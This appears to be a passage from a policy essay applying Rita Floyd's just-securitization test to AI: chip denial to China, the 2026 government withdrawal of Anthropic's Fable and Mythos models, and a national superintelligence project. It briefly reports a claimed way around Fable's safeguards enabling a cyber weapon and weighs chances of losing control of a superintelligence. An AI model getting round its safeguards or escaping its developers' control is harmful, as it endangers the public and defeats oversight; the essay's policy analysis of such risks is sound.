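Wæver thought it was usually better to keep an issue out of security politics, but he left others to work out the exceptions. Rita Floyd proposed a test for them in her 2019 book *The Morality of Security*. She adapted it from the just war tradition, centuries of argument about when people may go to war and how they may fight. *Symposium introduction* lists five conditions that anyone must meet before resorting to emergency measures. The AI examples in the table are invented.

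| Condition | What Floyd means by it | An AI policy that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| A real threat | A danger likely enough to end or fundamentally change people's lives, a political order, a species or an ecosystem | Emergency powers against a rival's better shopping software |
| A referent object worth protecting | It meets basic human needs and respects those of outsiders | Controls that only keep a repressive government in power |
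| A sincere purpose | Leaders are trying to protect what they say they are protecting | A security order that punishes a critic |
| Proportionality | The protection outweighs the harm, and no other benefit counts | A harmful ban that officials defend by citing domestic firms' profits |
| Better prospects than milder measures | Emergency action is likelier to work than ordinary politics or inaction | A ban on a model when a software fix would do as well |

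Officials who meet all five conditions may act, but they must aim only at the threat they named, choose effective measures that do the least harm, and respect certain human rights. Once the threat is gone, they must end the measures, preferably with a public announcement, and try to prevent a relapse.

In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd applied the test to Britain's first Covid lockdown. She judged that the disease threatened people's lives but not the existence of the National Health Service. She thought the lockdown was probably proportionate in March and April 2020, but became harder to justify as missed cancer treatments and economic damage mounted. She also thought ministers could have tried voluntary shielding first, so they were allowed but not obliged to impose a lockdown.

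*States, last resort and the obligation to securitize* (Floyd, 2019) examines when a government has a duty to take emergency measures. If the government had to exhaust every alternative first, it would almost never have this duty, because someone could always negotiate for another week. If emergency measures only had to look like the best option, the government would be obliged to use them even when they had a 51 percent chance of success and a political solution had a 49 percent chance. Floyd's middle position is that the duty begins once the government has tried each plausible alternative at least once and failed.

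Floyd extended this argument in *The Duty to Secure* (2024). According to Baciu's review, she holds that an unjust state must protect the people in its territory but may not use emergency measures to defend its own regime. The Chinese government could therefore have a duty to protect its citizens from an AI system that nobody controls, but no right to use emergency powers to stop AI from weakening its censorship. Baciu objects that the book doesn't settle whose idea of justice applies. American and Chinese officials would certainly fill in the table differently, and Americans would also disagree among themselves.

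### Denying advanced chips to a rival

Floyd's test covers only measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable because of the harm they do or risk. Routine chip licensing falls below that threshold, while keeping advanced chips from a whole country to hold back its AI industry comes closer.

Under Floyd's test, Anthropic and Nvidia's disagreement over timing is about the first condition. Two people can agree that the United States is worth protecting, but if one expects AI to decide the balance of power within a few years and the other expects that to take decades, only the first will see a likely threat to survival now.

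Whether a security framing is justified also depends on its stated purpose. Jake Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead would justify it only if Chinese leadership in AI were itself a threat to survival. The goal also doesn't define when the danger would be over, so nobody could say when the controls should end.

The H200 sales also count against the policy. Floyd requires a sincere purpose, and the sales suggested that officials did not see Chinese access to advanced chips as such a threat.

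### Keeping a dangerous model off the market

Suppose a company is about to release a model that an amateur could use to shut down hospitals and power stations. No other model can do this, and the company has no fix. A temporary ban would probably meet all five conditions. The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 is a harder case because the government and Anthropic disagreed about most of the facts.

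*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the accounts of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Anthropic. Sacks said that a way around Fable's safeguards had enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and other public models could find them too. If Sacks was right, the danger was serious and officials had already tried a milder measure. If Anthropic was right, the ban removed only one of several sources of the same ability and could not have achieved much.

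They would also disagree about the harm. Anthropic showed the research to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity", according to the think tank CEPA. Rozenshtein adds that controls on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the episode gave foreign customers a reason not to rely on American AI. Under Floyd's proportionality rule, all these harms count against the ban, while any gain for Anthropic's competitors doesn't count in its favour.

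The government's sincerity was also in doubt. Just Security said it was unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, but his satisfaction is weak evidence of the motive behind the letter because Howard Lutnick signed it. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the same White House, called the order "baffling" in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, because the administration had been willing to loosen chip controls.

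The ban looks least justified under Floyd's rules of conduct. RUSI distinguishes access for governments, independent evaluators and the defenders who use models to find flaws. An order that stopped public sales of Fable but spared evaluators and defenders would have fit the danger better. Even on Sacks's account, the ban on Mythos is hard to defend, because the reported problem concerned Fable's safeguards and Anthropic supplied Mythos only to a small group of organizations.

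### A national project to build superhuman AI first

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the proposal for an AI version of the Manhattan Project as an example of what securitization can make acceptable.

Floyd counts harm to bystanders and even to the people making the threat, so her test gives a very different answer from a purely national calculation. In the earlier hypothetical, a government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If China does build one, its developers also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. Suppose, crudely, that losing control harms all 8 billion people, Chinese domination harms only the 340 million Americans, and each person harmed counts equally.

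Building then harms 800 million people on average (10 percent of 8 billion). Holding back harms about 221 million on average, from a 2 percent chance of disaster for everyone and an 18 percent chance of domination for Americans, so the project clearly fails the test.

Changing one assumption can reverse this result. If Chinese developers had a 60% chance of losing control, holding back would harm about 987 million people on average. If they had only a 10% chance of losing control but China would dominate everyone outside its borders, the average would be about 1.35 billion. Supporters and opponents of a national project could therefore apply the same rule and differ only in their guesses about Chinese engineering and intentions, which neither side can check. The project would also need better prospects than milder measures such as an agreement with inspections, and a government that has never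 seriously tried to negotiate such an agreement is poorly placed to compare the two.

### Ordinary law and shared security

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want governments to manage AI as a risk and eventually treat it as a matter of normal politics, where people can weigh safety against other goals. Abiri similarly objects that security language turns choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival.

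In a 2019 report by the national commission on AI, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells assigned 10.7 percent of their codes to militarization and 3.3 percent to regulation. In Biden's 2023 order, they assigned 1.6 percent to militarization and 20.3 percent to regulation. They think the difference partly reflects each institution's job.

They point out that reporting duties like those in Biden's order are standard for medicines and aircraft. But they think the government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. That seems too pessimistic, because governments approve every new drug and airliner without declaring an emergency. They also acknowledge a drawback of their own approach, since constant talk of risk can make people feel permanently insecure.

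Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are less hostile to national security than their paper's conclusion suggests. A government that limits what models can reveal about biological weapons, or screens orders for synthetic DNA, protects other countries as well as its own. If it makes companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, it also keeps those weights from criminals. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the referent object (what is to be protected) matters less than how officials describe the threat and which measures they choose.

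Paul Roe, one of Floyd's critics in the same symposium, goes further and argues that security can mean changing a relationship. If young people are burgling houses, the police can arrest them, homeowners can fit alarms, or the town can offer training that leads to jobs. Chip denial resembles the arrests, and guarding model weights resembles the alarms. The US–China incident channel and joint research on verification are small steps towards security that rivals can have only together.

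Unlike raising an alarm, shared security requires the other side's cooperation. It also leaves open who decides what both sides need, and Hobson and Corry feared that the most powerful states would decide for everyone. *Progressive and Regressive Securitisation* observes that governments had the option of a transnational response to Covid-19, yet the pandemic still reinforced a return to national security thinking.

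### When ordinary politics is too slow

Defenders of emergency action can reply that legislators take years to act, while AI models gain dangerous abilities in months. Floyd accepts part of this point, admitting that innocent people may die while a government tries milder measures and that this is a moral reason not to wait.

The criminologist Ian Loader doubted that officials would use Floyd's test, because gathering and weighing evidence takes time and people in an emergency say they have none. They may also deny that they are securitizing anything. Floyd replied that the British government had time to think during the Covid pandemic, since two weeks passed between Boris Johnson's first advice that people with symptoms stay at home and the legal lockdown. Lutnick's letter came only three days after Fable's release.

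The need for speed is a better reason to prepare powers in advance than to improvise them. Trump's order setting up voluntary access to new models was ten days old when Lutnick acted. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that the letter imposed the mandatory approval the order had ruled out, with even less process. Congress could instead decide beforehand who may suspend a model and on what evidence. It could also require developers to report serious incidents to officials within 24 hours.

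In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht urged Congress to pass a modest law soon, even if a later one might be better. He cited the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in haste after the September 11 attacks, as an example of late legislation that gives the executive more power.

### Emergencies that change the political order

Loader also thought Floyd's theory was about limiting power and had little to offer people who wanted to transform politics. In *Transformative securitization*, Holm and Dreyer describe cases in which people use an existential threat to rebuild a political order as well as defend it. They draw on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of natality, the human capacity to begin something new.

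Holm and Dreyer call securitization transformative when citizens take part from below, the break with routine can make decisions more democratic, and institutions or norms change permanently. They studied how Denmark and Norway responded to Covid-19, the war in Ukraine and climate change. Some responses strengthened the executive and narrowed debate, but in climate politics citizens demanded lasting change on behalf of future generations.

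The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos doesn't fit this description, because one cabinet secretary acted by private letter and created no institution. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan for atomic energy fits only partly, because it would have changed world politics but was written by a small group of officials and experts. A closer match for AI would be a public campaign that persuaded legislatures to create an international inspectorate. But popular support would not guarantee a good design, and a lasting institution is harder to correct than a temporary order.

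### Keeping emergency powers reversible

Fiona de Londras, a law professor, warned in the symposium that counterterrorism rules had become nearly impossible to undo because they were now part of ordinary law and many institutions worked with them. Floyd's test covers only exceptional measures, so it might not apply to these rules at all. Floyd agreed, and suggested that a separate test for routine security measures should give more weight to procedure and public consent.

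Leicht, who warned in 2025 that securitization would be hard to reverse, now expects a ratchet in which officials impose a harsh restriction, retreat partway after protests, and keep the rest. American export controls show how an emergency can become normal. After the main statute lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls in force by renewing a national emergency every year until Congress passed a new law in 2018.

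An expiry date therefore works only if renewal is difficult. A law might, for example, let the Commerce Department suspend a model for 14 days and require a court to approve any extension. Under such a law, the department would have had to present its evidence to a judge to keep Fable off the market for 18 days.

The judge would need technical advice from someone other than the department. Leicht wants outside evaluators to develop more expertise than the intelligence agencies have. He also mentions a common comparison with the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence about a crash but can't regulate airlines. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei also wrote, in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, that any decision to block a model should be based on third-party assessment, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

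Disclosure has to be partial at first, because publishing a working method of attack would help attackers. Officials could still immediately announce the legal basis, the type of danger and the expiry date, show the evidence to judges and legislators with clearances, and publish the rest after a fix. Leicht also wants protection for whistleblowers and as little classification as possible. He argues that once the important facts are secret, intelligence agencies can claim that only they understand the problem.

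These safeguards suit some emergency measures better than others. A government can return a model to the market in a day. It can also reopen chip sales, but the factories China built in the meantime will remain. If a national project produced a superintelligence that its developers couldn't control, an expiry date would be useless, so legislators would have to review the project before it began.
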